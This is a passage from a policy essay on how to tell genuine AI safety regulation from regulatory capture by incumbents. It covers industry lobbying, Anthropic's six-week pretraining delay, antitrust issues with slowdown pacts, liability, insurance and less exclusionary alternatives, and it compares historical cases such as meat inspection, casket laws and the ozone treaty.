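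Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the EU AI Act's "high risk" category, which carries strict legal requirements, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for licensing. Trade associations make it easier for companies to take different positions in public and in private. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that the associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts said that the largest members have more control over what the associations do. A company can therefore endorse a bill while its association tries to defeat it, and officials may mistake the association's view for the industry's consensus.

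Lobbying figures show who has access to policymakers. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them, according to research that Wei and colleagues cite. In 2023, senior members of the European Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI with industry. These figures are old, and they don't show what anyone asked for.

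Campaign donors' aims are clearer, because they usually announce what they want. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that it would support "like-minded candidates" and oppose those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. AIAL names Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Mark Zuckerberg as backers of tens of millions of dollars in super PAC money for "industry-friendly policies". A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

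Brockman co-founded OpenAI and Zuckerberg runs Meta, so some of the money spent against strict rules comes from leaders of companies those rules would cover. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest developers all support safety laws because the laws protect them. It also casts some doubt on OpenAI's calls for regulation, though Brockman's politics may differ from the company's, and a donor who wants "industry-friendly" rules might still welcome a weak federal law.

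### Sacks's challenge to the leading developers

Restraint is better evidence of a company's motives than any statement, because a company that holds back gives something up even if no law ever passes. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. David Sacks, who by then chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on September 13 that they should go ahead (Townhall, 2026). He argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, so they can slow down without a new approval process or a suspension of antitrust law. He added that they have selfish reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers dislike unpredictable models. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory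 capture".

The usual reply is that one company's restraint doesn't bind its rivals. Suppose three companies each create a third of the danger and one of them stops work for six months. The danger falls by a third at most. If the other two hire its engineers and win its customers, the danger falls by less, and the most cautious company loses ground. A company that sincerely fears AI might therefore keep going while asking for a law that covers everyone, but so might a company that wants a barrier against competitors. Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow, because a refusal to slow down unilaterally is consistent with either motive.

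The reply is weaker if Sacks is right that only two companies matter and their lead is growing, because each then has a single rival to worry about, and that rival has said it agrees. Amodei disputes this premise, writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Sacks also suggests that the two companies could most easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to. But a pact between two dominant competitors to hold back a product could well violate antitrust law, and in the same post Sacks accuses them of wanting to form a cartel.

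The record since September supports Amodei on one point. Sacks accused the companies of seeking an approval process that would override product liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a November passage in which Amodei rejects this. Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states are free to exceed. An incumbent seeking protection would ask for compliance to shield it from liability and for federal law to prevent states from setting stricter rules. However, the essay is not binding, and the wording of a bill could still differ.

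### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic did some of what Sacks had asked. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law and listed steps the company was taking without one. The best known is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining (the initial stage of training) its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on the delay. Amodei's two main reasons are to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what people intend. He says no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is half of Anthropic's lead if the company is three months ahead of its nearest rival.

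Anthropic's safety measures also take staff and time away from developing more capable models. Mynavi News reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, many of them from capability teams, and was moving more than 100 others. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues against treating Anthropic's delay of pretraining as a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company kept releasing products that earn money, including two new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Its prospectus, filed on October 26, had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to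 investors.

The last of these criticisms weakens the first. A company can exaggerate in an essay at little risk, but a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, which is why Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than the essay, but it doesn't confirm the exact dates or that safety was the only reason for the delay.

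WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, notes that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45. This doesn't show that the delay cost the company nothing, because other events could also have raised the price. A stock index provider was adding Anthropic at the close, which forced index funds to buy, as Tech Trenches concedes. Amodei's essay also said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own and that Claude had sped up the work, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day.

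Amodei wants the law to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying 14. That gap fits the reply to Sacks, because a company can wait that long without falling behind only if its rivals wait too. It would also fit a company that wanted credit for a small gesture. The longer wait would apply to models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so it would most affect whichever company was ahead. That makes it an odd choice for a leader trying to hold back its rivals.

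Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts by confirming the dates and the staff moves. In September Anthropic promised to give such evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't fully kept the promise, partly to protect trade secrets.

For now, the delay is modest evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about the danger. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have been less likely to accept a six-week delay, though it might have if it expected the publicity to help pass the law. Even if Anthropic is sincere, its proposed rules might not work. thezvi, who supports much of the plan, worries that a company that ignored the spirit of the required risk reports could easily game them.

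### Reverse regulatory capture

Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. A company that would have to spend $50 million on testing wins more sympathy by claiming that its rivals wrote the rule to crush startups than by complaining about the cost. Some commentators use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for alleging capture to defeat a rule that would bind the accuser. The result is itself capture if the defeated rule would have protected the public.

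Wei and colleagues question Marc Andreessen's sincerity, but having an interest in the outcome doesn't make his accusations or Anthropic's warnings false. Someone who stands to lose money from a bill has good reason to read it closely, and may be the first to notice a clause that only excludes competitors. Carpenter and Moss's standard works here too. The accuser should be able to name the clause, explain how it harms the public and show that an incumbent worked to get it.

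It also helps to know what people said before they had money at stake. Amodei was working on the risks of AI by 2016, years before he founded Anthropic, so he didn't invent the danger to protect the company's market share. His views on which laws to pass are more recent, and he has held them while running a company those laws would affect. The same check applies to an investor who first speaks up for small startups when a bill threatens his largest holding.

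An accusation of regulatory capture deserves more attention when it comes from someone the rule would exempt or even help. Companies that a bill would bind have a reason to allege capture whether or not it occurred, and if they do so equally often in both cases, their accusation doesn't change the odds that it occurred. A small developer below the bill's threshold isn't trying to escape the requirements when it says the bill favors incumbents, though it may fear that legislators will lower the threshold later.

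## Comparing the rule with less exclusionary alternatives

The last step in judging a bill is to compare it with less restrictive alternatives. Courts and trade tribunals have made such comparisons for decades, because governments often present protection for local businesses as protection for the public.

### The trade-law test and clove cigarettes

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have agreed that technical rules for products may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. The rules also may not treat imports worse than similar domestic products.

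A country that asks a tribunal to find a rule unnecessary usually has to name an alternative that restricts trade less, contributes as much to the rule's aim and is reasonably available. It can't win by arguing that the other government should accept more risk, because each government chooses how much protection it wants.

The United States lost a case under these rules over a ban that had a real health purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* (2012) explains that a 2009 law banned all flavored cigarettes except menthol. Congress wanted fewer young people to start smoking. Most of the clove cigarettes sold in the country came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. Indonesia complained that the law broke both limits.

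A WTO panel rejected Indonesia's claim that the US ban on clove cigarettes was unnecessary, because Indonesia had listed many alternatives without showing that any of them would protect young people as well as the ban did. But the panel ruled against the United States on unequal treatment. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, it did so because the law favored domestic menthol cigarettes over similar imported clove cigarettes.

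The United States defended the exemption by arguing that a menthol ban would send millions of smokers into withdrawal, strain the health system and create a black market. The WTO's Appellate Body was not convinced, because menthol smokers are addicted to nicotine and could have switched to ordinary cigarettes. It upheld the panel's decision in April 2012 (Tobacco Control Laws, *Indonesia v. United States*).

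Congress could have complied with the ruling, without letting teenagers buy clove cigarettes, by banning menthol cigarettes too. Instead, it kept both the clove ban and the menthol exemption, and the two countries settled in 2014.

A bill's exemptions therefore deserve as much attention as its requirements. Suppose an AI bill puts strict duties on open-weight models but exempts equally capable closed models, which the largest developers sell. Its supporters would need to show that the danger justifies treating the two differently. They can justify stricter rules on release, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But that wouldn't explain why only open-weight developers should have to report accidents during training.

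### Why American courts disagreed about caskets

Trade law protects foreign exporters, so it doesn't help a startup that its own government shuts out. American courts dealt with that situation when independent casket sellers challenged laws in several states that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets.

The federal courts of appeals that heard these cases all used a lenient standard called rational basis review. A law survives if it is rationally connected to any legitimate purpose, even one the legislature never considered. The judges disagreed about whether protecting an industry from competition is itself a legitimate purpose.

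In Craigmiles v. Giles (2002), the court considered a Tennessee law that required casket sellers to complete about two years of training and pass an exam. The state said the law protected public health and grieving customers. But Tennessee didn't require anyone to be buried in a casket, and it set no standards for the caskets funeral directors sold, so a licensed director could sell a flimsy one at a high price. The court concluded that the requirement only protected funeral directors from cheaper competitors, and that this was not a legitimate purpose.

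Two years later, in Powers v. Harris (2004), another court upheld a similar law in Oklahoma, where a would-be casket seller had to serve an apprenticeship that included embalming 25 bodies. The majority held that a state may favor a local industry unless it breaks a federal law or a specific part of the Constitution. The judges reasoned that legislatures routinely hand out economic favors and that voters can object at the next election. One judge rejected this reasoning but agreed with the result because he thought the law might protect consumers.

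The third case, St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille (2013), began when Louisiana's funeral board ordered a community of Benedictine monks to stop selling the wooden caskets they made. To sell them legally, the monks would have had to build a funeral home with embalming equipment and employ a full-time funeral director. Eight of the board's nine members came from the funeral trade. The court accepted that a law may favor an industry if it also plausibly serves the public, but it found no such benefit here and sided with the monks. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, leaving the disagreement with the Oklahoma decision unresolved.

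The Oklahoma judges had a respectable reason for restraint, since nobody elected them to choose the state's economic policy. That reason doesn't apply to legislators, whose job is to decide whether a favor to an industry justifies the burden on everyone else.

Even the stricter decisions require little of a law. Tennessee and Louisiana lost because their laws protected almost nobody, and neither court required the state to choose the least restrictive way of protecting people. An AI testing law would pass easily, because a test might reveal a danger. A bill that fails the casket test is almost certainly self-serving, but a bill can pass and still exclude far more companies than necessary.

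### Competitors who regulate their own market

The Supreme Court considered who makes the rules in North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015). Dentists in the state had been losing teeth-whitening customers to cheaper salons and mall kiosks. Practicing dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering other providers to stop. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an antitrust case, the board claimed the immunity that states have when they regulate.

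The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the same market. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was a state agency and that this should have settled the matter. He also asked how many practicing dentists a board could have before they controlled it, which the majority hadn't made clear.

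Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the effort could not rely on the government to lead. The companies know more about testing their models than any official does, so their advice would be valuable. But if a legislature made the body's standards compulsory, the three companies would be writing rules for their competitors. An official with no stake in the market should be able to reject any standard and should have to give reasons for approving one.

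### A procedure for comparing bills

Someone judging an AI bill can borrow from these cases and compare it with its alternatives in four steps:

1. Fix the level of protection, before considering who would gain.
2. List other rules that might provide it.
3. Reject the ones that would protect people appreciably less.
4. Choose the one that excludes the fewest competitors.

The level of protection should be described as a result that several rules could achieve, such as "someone who doesn't profit from a model tests it for dangerous abilities and can stop its release." Describing it as "every developer has a license" decides the recommendation in advance, because only a licensing rule can meet it.

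Trade law rejects any alternative that contributes less to the aim. A legislator can be more flexible, because a slightly weaker rule may save a great deal of competition. Suppose she has these options, with invented figures and the earlier loss of $3,400 trillion:

| Option | Cut in the probability of catastrophe | Cost over ten years, including lost competition |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for all developers | 20 in 100,000 | $205 billion |
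| The same tests for large developers, public testing for small ones | 19 in 100,000 | $60 billion |
| Published safety plans only | 4 in 100,000 | $5 billion |

Each reduction in risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth $34 billion. Moving from licenses to the second option gives up $34 billion of protection to save $145 billion, which is worthwhile. Relying on published plans alone would give up $544 billion of protection to save $200 billion, so she should reject that option even though it excludes the fewest companies.

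Small changes in the probabilities can change the answer. If the second option cut the probability by only 15 in 100,000, it would give up $170 billion of protection, and licenses would be better. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so the legislator has to compare what the rules would make people do: which developers each rule would miss, what the tests could reveal, and who could stop a release. If two rules are the same in these ways, she has no good reason to choose the one that shuts out more companies.

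### Thresholds and publicly paid tests

A size threshold only determines which companies have to follow the other rules, so it protects nobody by itself. It spares small companies the fixed costs of compliance but leaves the public exposed to any danger they create. It can also be captured, since an incumbent might lobby for a lower threshold to burden its rivals, and a fast-growing company might lobby for a higher one to stay exempt.

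A bill can use different measures of size for different duties. *Be It Enacted*, a draft federal law from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, would require developers that spend heavily on AI research to publish their approach to safety. Developers with many users would have to publish a document describing how their models are supposed to behave. Ball's example is Safe Superintelligence, which spends large sums on research but plans no product until it has built superintelligence. It would have to publish its safety approach but not the document on model behavior, since it has no product. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably have only the second duty. A single threshold would either miss one of these companies or give both of them duties that make little sense.

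The government could also protect small companies by paying for their tests. If a test costs $2 million a year and 50 small developers need one, the government would pay $100 million a year, far less than the $20 billion a year of lost competition in the earlier illustration. The public would get the same protection as if the developers paid.

Public money doesn't remove every barrier, because a small company still has to prepare for the test, fix any problems found and perhaps delay a product. Legislators could also easily undermine the arrangement by keeping the duty to test but cutting the funding, which would leave small companies waiting in line while large ones pay for private tests. A deadline would help, such as letting the duty lapse if no tester arrives within 60 days. But some models would then go untested, so this is safer for ordinary models than for those with the most dangerous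 abilities.

### Liability and losses that no company could pay

Liability excludes fewer entrants than any other design here, because it lets anyone enter the market and makes companies pay for the harm they cause. A Townhall column by Erick Erickson, who says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of it, points out that liability grows with what a product does, while the cost of an audit is fixed. This is a good argument for using liability against harms that a company can pay for, such as fraud or a faulty medical product.

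Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Suppose a company with $1 trillion in assets could take a precaution that would lower the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The precaution is worth $100 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the company, because its owners can't lose more than the $1 trillion. If the precaution costs $5 billion, the company will skip it, even though the public benefit is 20 times the cost. The incentive is even weaker for companies with fewer assets. For a startup with $10 million, the same precaution is worth only $10,000.

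Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy, in which courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A company would then pay for some of the risk while it still had the money. But this works only if victims can sue over a smaller accident before a catastrophe happens, and a jury would have to estimate how likely that accident was to become one.

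Incumbents can capture liability law by persuading legislators to cap damages or to protect any company that follows an approved procedure. Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957. A cap may seem good for competition because it helps startups as well as incumbents, but it also weakens their incentive to be careful.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make up for some of the weakness of liability. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for risky practices and refuse to cover the worst ones. But insurance also makes the developer less careful, because the insurer will pay. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes spread good safety practices, but they have also underpriced risks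 to win customers and encouraged box-checking.

Trout concludes that a broad requirement for ordinary insurance would be a poor choice for frontier AI. He prefers a narrow one that makes a few major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialized insurer that they own together. With no rival to undercut it, the insurer could charge a realistic price. He would also bar each developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, since the money would never leave the company.

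Requiring large AI companies to buy insurance from an insurer they own would exclude few small companies at first. But as with North Carolina's dental board, established companies would have power over their competitors. An entrant that grew large enough to need insurance would have to buy it from its competitors' insurer, which could overcharge it or demand practices that only the owners had already adopted. A public regulator would need to approve the insurer's prices and hear appeals.

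The insurer's money is limited too. If it could pay at most $50 billion, it would have no more financial reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent a $50 billion accident. Insurance is therefore a plausible way to address large accidents, but a weak safeguard against extinction. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and he admits that policymakers would have to intervene for insurance to bring the benefits he describes.

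### Private regulators and approval before release

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government would set the required results, such as a limit on how often a model helps with dangerous requests, and license private companies to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these companies as its regulator. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. A small developer might find a regulator whose methods suited it, so this system could exclude fewer entrants than a single government procedure.

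Competition among private regulators might also lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked a rating. With so few frontier developers, a private regulator that lost one client might lose a quarter of its income. Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the intermediaries through which companies can influence policy. A public office could assign regulators to developers, but this would remove much of the competition that made the idea attractive.

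Approval before release gives the strongest protection against dangers that tests can reveal, because the model stays off the market until an official is satisfied. It does nothing about accidents during training unless the law also covers training and internal use. It hurts companies that can't afford to wait, and it gives incumbents the greatest opportunity to capture the regulator, because the agency controls who enters the market, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines.

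A less restrictive version lets developers release a model unless the government can show that it is dangerous. Under the draft federal law described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. This would make it harder for a slow or hostile official to keep out an entrant, because the company could release its model without waiting for approval. But it would also make it harder to stop a dangerous model when officials lacked evidence or time.

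The choice between approval in advance and a less exclusionary rule depends on whether someone can undo a harmful release. A developer can switch off a closed model after a court order, if the model hasn't already caused a disaster or escaped its control, but it can't recall an open-weight model. Approval in advance is therefore easiest to justify when nobody can undo the release and tests have found a specific, very dangerous ability. For most other models, required tests, public money for small developers and a power to stop a release would give much of the same protection and exclude fewer companies. Liability can handle the harms that companies can pay for.

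### When competitors agree to slow down

Developers could also agree to slow down without any new law, so small companies would need no license and pay no new costs. But the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price fixing and bare agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

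Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output. The firm says a judge would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

A rule that restricts competition may be illegal even if it is meant to protect safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act and an industry couldn't overrule that choice. A safety pact among AI developers would rest on a similar claim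 that competition is dangerous.

In Buist v. Anthropic, filed on September 18, 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on public statements by the companies' executives. In his call to "pace the frontier", Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

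The plaintiffs say the slowdown would reduce the value of their subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT and Claude. They don't claim the danger is fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, as saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs still have to show that the executives made an agreement. Several executives endorsed the same essay, but each company could have decided on its own to slow down.

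### Whether a slowdown would be a cartel

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Some senators had tried to attach such an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse", and David Sacks accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel.

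The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made the charge more sharply, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him as saying that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The combination matters because a pact alone is a poor way to keep out competitors. If four companies stop training larger models for six months, a fifth can use the time to catch up. But if a law also stops the fifth, the four can save money on research without losing customers. A pact is therefore most suspicious when its members also want rules that hold back outsiders.

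The terms of a pact between AI companies are better evidence of its purpose than the word "cartel". A safety pact would limit specific dangerous work, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without supervision, and would end when the companies passed agreed tests. It would not restrict prices, customers or ordinary products. A cartel would have reason to slow whatever work was expensive and to let its members decide when the pact ended. But even a sincere safety pact would save its members money, so lower research spending doesn't prove a bad motive.

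AI companies can cooperate on much safety work without an antitrust exemption. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of an intrusion, as long as they didn't share prices or business plans. AI developers could share warnings about vulnerabilities and accidents in a similar way. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told The Verge that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work of this kind. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also said the companies could cooperate on safety without a waiver. A joint decision about how fast to develop AI, or when to release it, is much harder to defend.

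Antitrust specialists mostly prefer guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the experts consulted wanted Congress to write a special exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries that used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that if regulators accepted safety as a reason to suppress competition, they would soon have to accept other social goals. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it doesn't report which expert gave which answer or how many took each position, so its paper is a better guide to the range of views than to how common each one was.

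Guidance has limits. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company in advance whether the department intends to challenge its plans, but it can later withdraw the letter. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched the program in July 2026 and withdrew a letter from 1987 four weeks later. A letter also can't stop private plaintiffs like those in the Buist case from suing.

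### The case for government supervision

If safety requires the leading companies to slow down, a law that makes each of them wait is better than a private pact. The companies wouldn't have to agree to anything, so they would need no antitrust exemption. The law could also bind a rival that refused to join a pact, which would remove the main reason for a cautious company to keep racing. Legislators would have to defend the delay in public, and people who thought it too long or too short could vote against them. One of the Chamber's experts similarly rejected an exemption and recommended regulation in advance.

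Some coordination might still be necessary, for example to agree on what counts as a dangerous test result. The conditions in the North Carolina case are a good model, although they concern states rather than federal agencies. Congress would state the policy, and officials would review each decision and be able to overrule it. The officials would also keep records of the meetings and exclude prices, customers and product plans from the discussion. Smaller developers and independent researchers should be able to attend, since they would be the first to notice a standard that only incumbents could meet.

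Airline regulation is the best argument against government supervision. The Civil Aeronautics Board supervised the airlines closely and kept competitors out anyway, so government supervision guarantees very little. It also depends on a government that wants to do it, and President Trump has dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax". These are reasons to limit the supervisor's power and make its decisions easy to challenge, but not good reasons to let the companies supervise themselves.

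### Safeguards after adoption

A rule that is the best choice when it passes may not remain so, because the technology will change and the companies will keep lobbying after most of the public has stopped paying attention.

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, but if the whole law expires after five years, the companies it binds only have to block its renewal to escape it. It is better to put expiry dates on the parts that exclude competitors or limit other governments. Ball's draft would block several kinds of state AI law for three years but keep the federal disclosure duties after that. A license requirement could likewise expire unless the regulator published evidence that the requirement had prevented something that testing alone would have missed.

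Thresholds need more frequent review. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold based on computing power will cover more companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this could draw the government's few experts away from the most dangerous systems. They also expect some developers to keep their models just below the threshold, which would lead regulators to investigate how each one was trained. A review every year or two would help, but it would also give incumbents a regular opportunity to ask for a lower threshold. To limit this, the law could let the regulator raise the threshold by an ordinary decision but lower it only after publishing evidence that smaller developers have acquired a dangerous ability.

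The regulator also needs money and expertise that don't come from the companies. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and finding independent funding for people who work on AI policy. In ten of their 17 interviews, interviewees mentioned industry influence over academics, who might otherwise be the natural choice to check a company's claims. A common fund like the one suggested for assessors could also support the regulator, as long as no developer could reduce its payment after an unwelcome decision. The fund should also cover computing power, because officials who can't run a model have to rely on what its developer reports.

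Finally, the law should limit how quickly people move between the regulator and the industry. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner at an AI agency might have a similar reason to favor a future employer. Federal law stops many senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but it doesn't generally stop them from taking a job with a company they regulated.

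A longer ban would make it harder to recruit experts, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Few would join an agency if they couldn't return to their profession for five years. A more practical rule might bar officials for a year or two from working for any developer whose models they had personally examined, and pay them during that time if they couldn't find other work. Officials who came from a developer would have to sell their shares in it and stay out of decisions about it. With only a few frontier companies to regulate, even this rule could leave the agency short of experts, so it should start training its own before it needs them.

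## How the tests sort past safety rules that incumbents supported

Large companies have often supported safety rules that covered their own products. Four well-documented examples are the American meat inspection law of 1906, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and American laws on toys (2008) and cigarettes (2009). All four are old enough to show who gained, who left the market and whether the danger fell, while it is too early to know this about the AI laws. The same tests apply to each: the size of the incumbent advantage, the effect on the danger, the companies' positions and the less restrictive alternatives.

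### Meat inspection and the Chicago packers

In the 1880s three Chicago companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, were transforming the meat trade by shipping refrigerated meat across the country. They wanted federal inspection mainly to help their exports. Between 1879 and 1881 Germany and other European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later. A government certificate might reopen those markets, and in 1891 Congress provided one at taxpayers' expense. By 1900 exports had recovered to $114 million.

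Scholars disagree about whether the meat was dangerous. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links the 1891 law to the Sherman Antitrust Act of the year before. He argues that both partly reflected fear of the Chicago packers' market power, felt by farmers who sold them livestock and by local slaughterhouses that were losing customers to their cheap beef. According to a passage quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, he found no evidence of a major health problem from beef at the time. If he is right, the packers' smaller rivals, rather than the packers, used health as a pretext.

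Other historians, including Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, see the meat laws as serving the public interest. Some of the best evidence for their view comes from Newman (2024), who argues in *Playing the Defense* that both the 1891 law and its 1906 successor were cronyism, but concedes that the Chicago packers sold pork infected with trichinosis and hog cholera. In the 1890s the packers also secretly sold meat that federal inspectors had condemned. Libecap's finding about beef doesn't address this evidence.

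The 1906 law followed Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, whose description of filthy packing plants reduced meat sales. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection, paid for by the packers, for all meat sold across state lines or abroad. The packers' representative told a House committee that they had "no objection" to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted smaller firms to face the same inspections, because a firm without inspectors lost no money on condemned animals. Two congressmen friendly to the packers rewrote the bill with their help. The final law kept compulsory inspection and added federal sanitary standards, but taxpayers paid for the inspections, and Congress dropped Beveridge's requirement to print dates on canned meat.

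Newman reports that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6 percent of its net worth to more than 9 percent. The large packers could meet the sanitary standards with few changes, but small ones had to rebuild their plants and buy separate machines. The industry estimated that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat, about a quarter of the total.

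These figures call for some caution. The estimate of the price increase came from opponents of the rules. The steep fall in the number of packers is also hard to reconcile with Newman's remark that the government was inspecting more plants than before. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60 percent in 1908 to 69 percent in 1919, but by then the First World War had multiplied their exports. It fell to 58 percent by 1929, after refrigerated trucks and grocery chains had helped their competitors. The law probably gave the Chicago packers a temporary advantage.

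The effect on health is harder to measure. Newman accepts that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but thinks cooking already prevented most of the harm and that inspectors condemned too much. A commission of doctors and veterinarians partly agreed, finding that the government could relax several condemnation rules without endangering anyone. The law therefore passes the test of reducing the danger, though the size of the reduction is unknown.

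The meat inspection law does worse when compared with the alternatives. When the Department of Agriculture decided that a plant was too small to justify the cost of an inspector, it made the plant stop selling across state lines. This protected the department's budget but not anyone's health. Requiring the department to send an inspector to any plant that asked, perhaps for part of the week, would have been just as safe and excluded fewer firms. Beveridge's proposed fee on each animal might have paid for this, because it would have raised more money as more plants joined. By shifting the cost to taxpayers, the packers saved money and left their smaller competitors dependent on a limited budget for inspections.

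By Carpenter and Moss's definitions, this looks like weak capture. The packers helped write the changes, and at least one change, removing dates from cans, served no obvious public purpose. But the bill kept inspection, and a legislator who believed diseased meat was a serious danger would have been right to vote for it.

The 1906 law also exempted meat sold within a single state. This exemption kept many local butchers in business, but it left their customers without federal protection until Congress extended the standards in 1967.

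### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs released chlorine high in the atmosphere, where each chlorine atom could destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but lobbied for delay in the meantime.

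*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont changed its position. The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s, but European governments refused to follow. As a result, American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market and were left with too many factories, so prices stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont's scientists had identified several substitutes, but the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs remained available.

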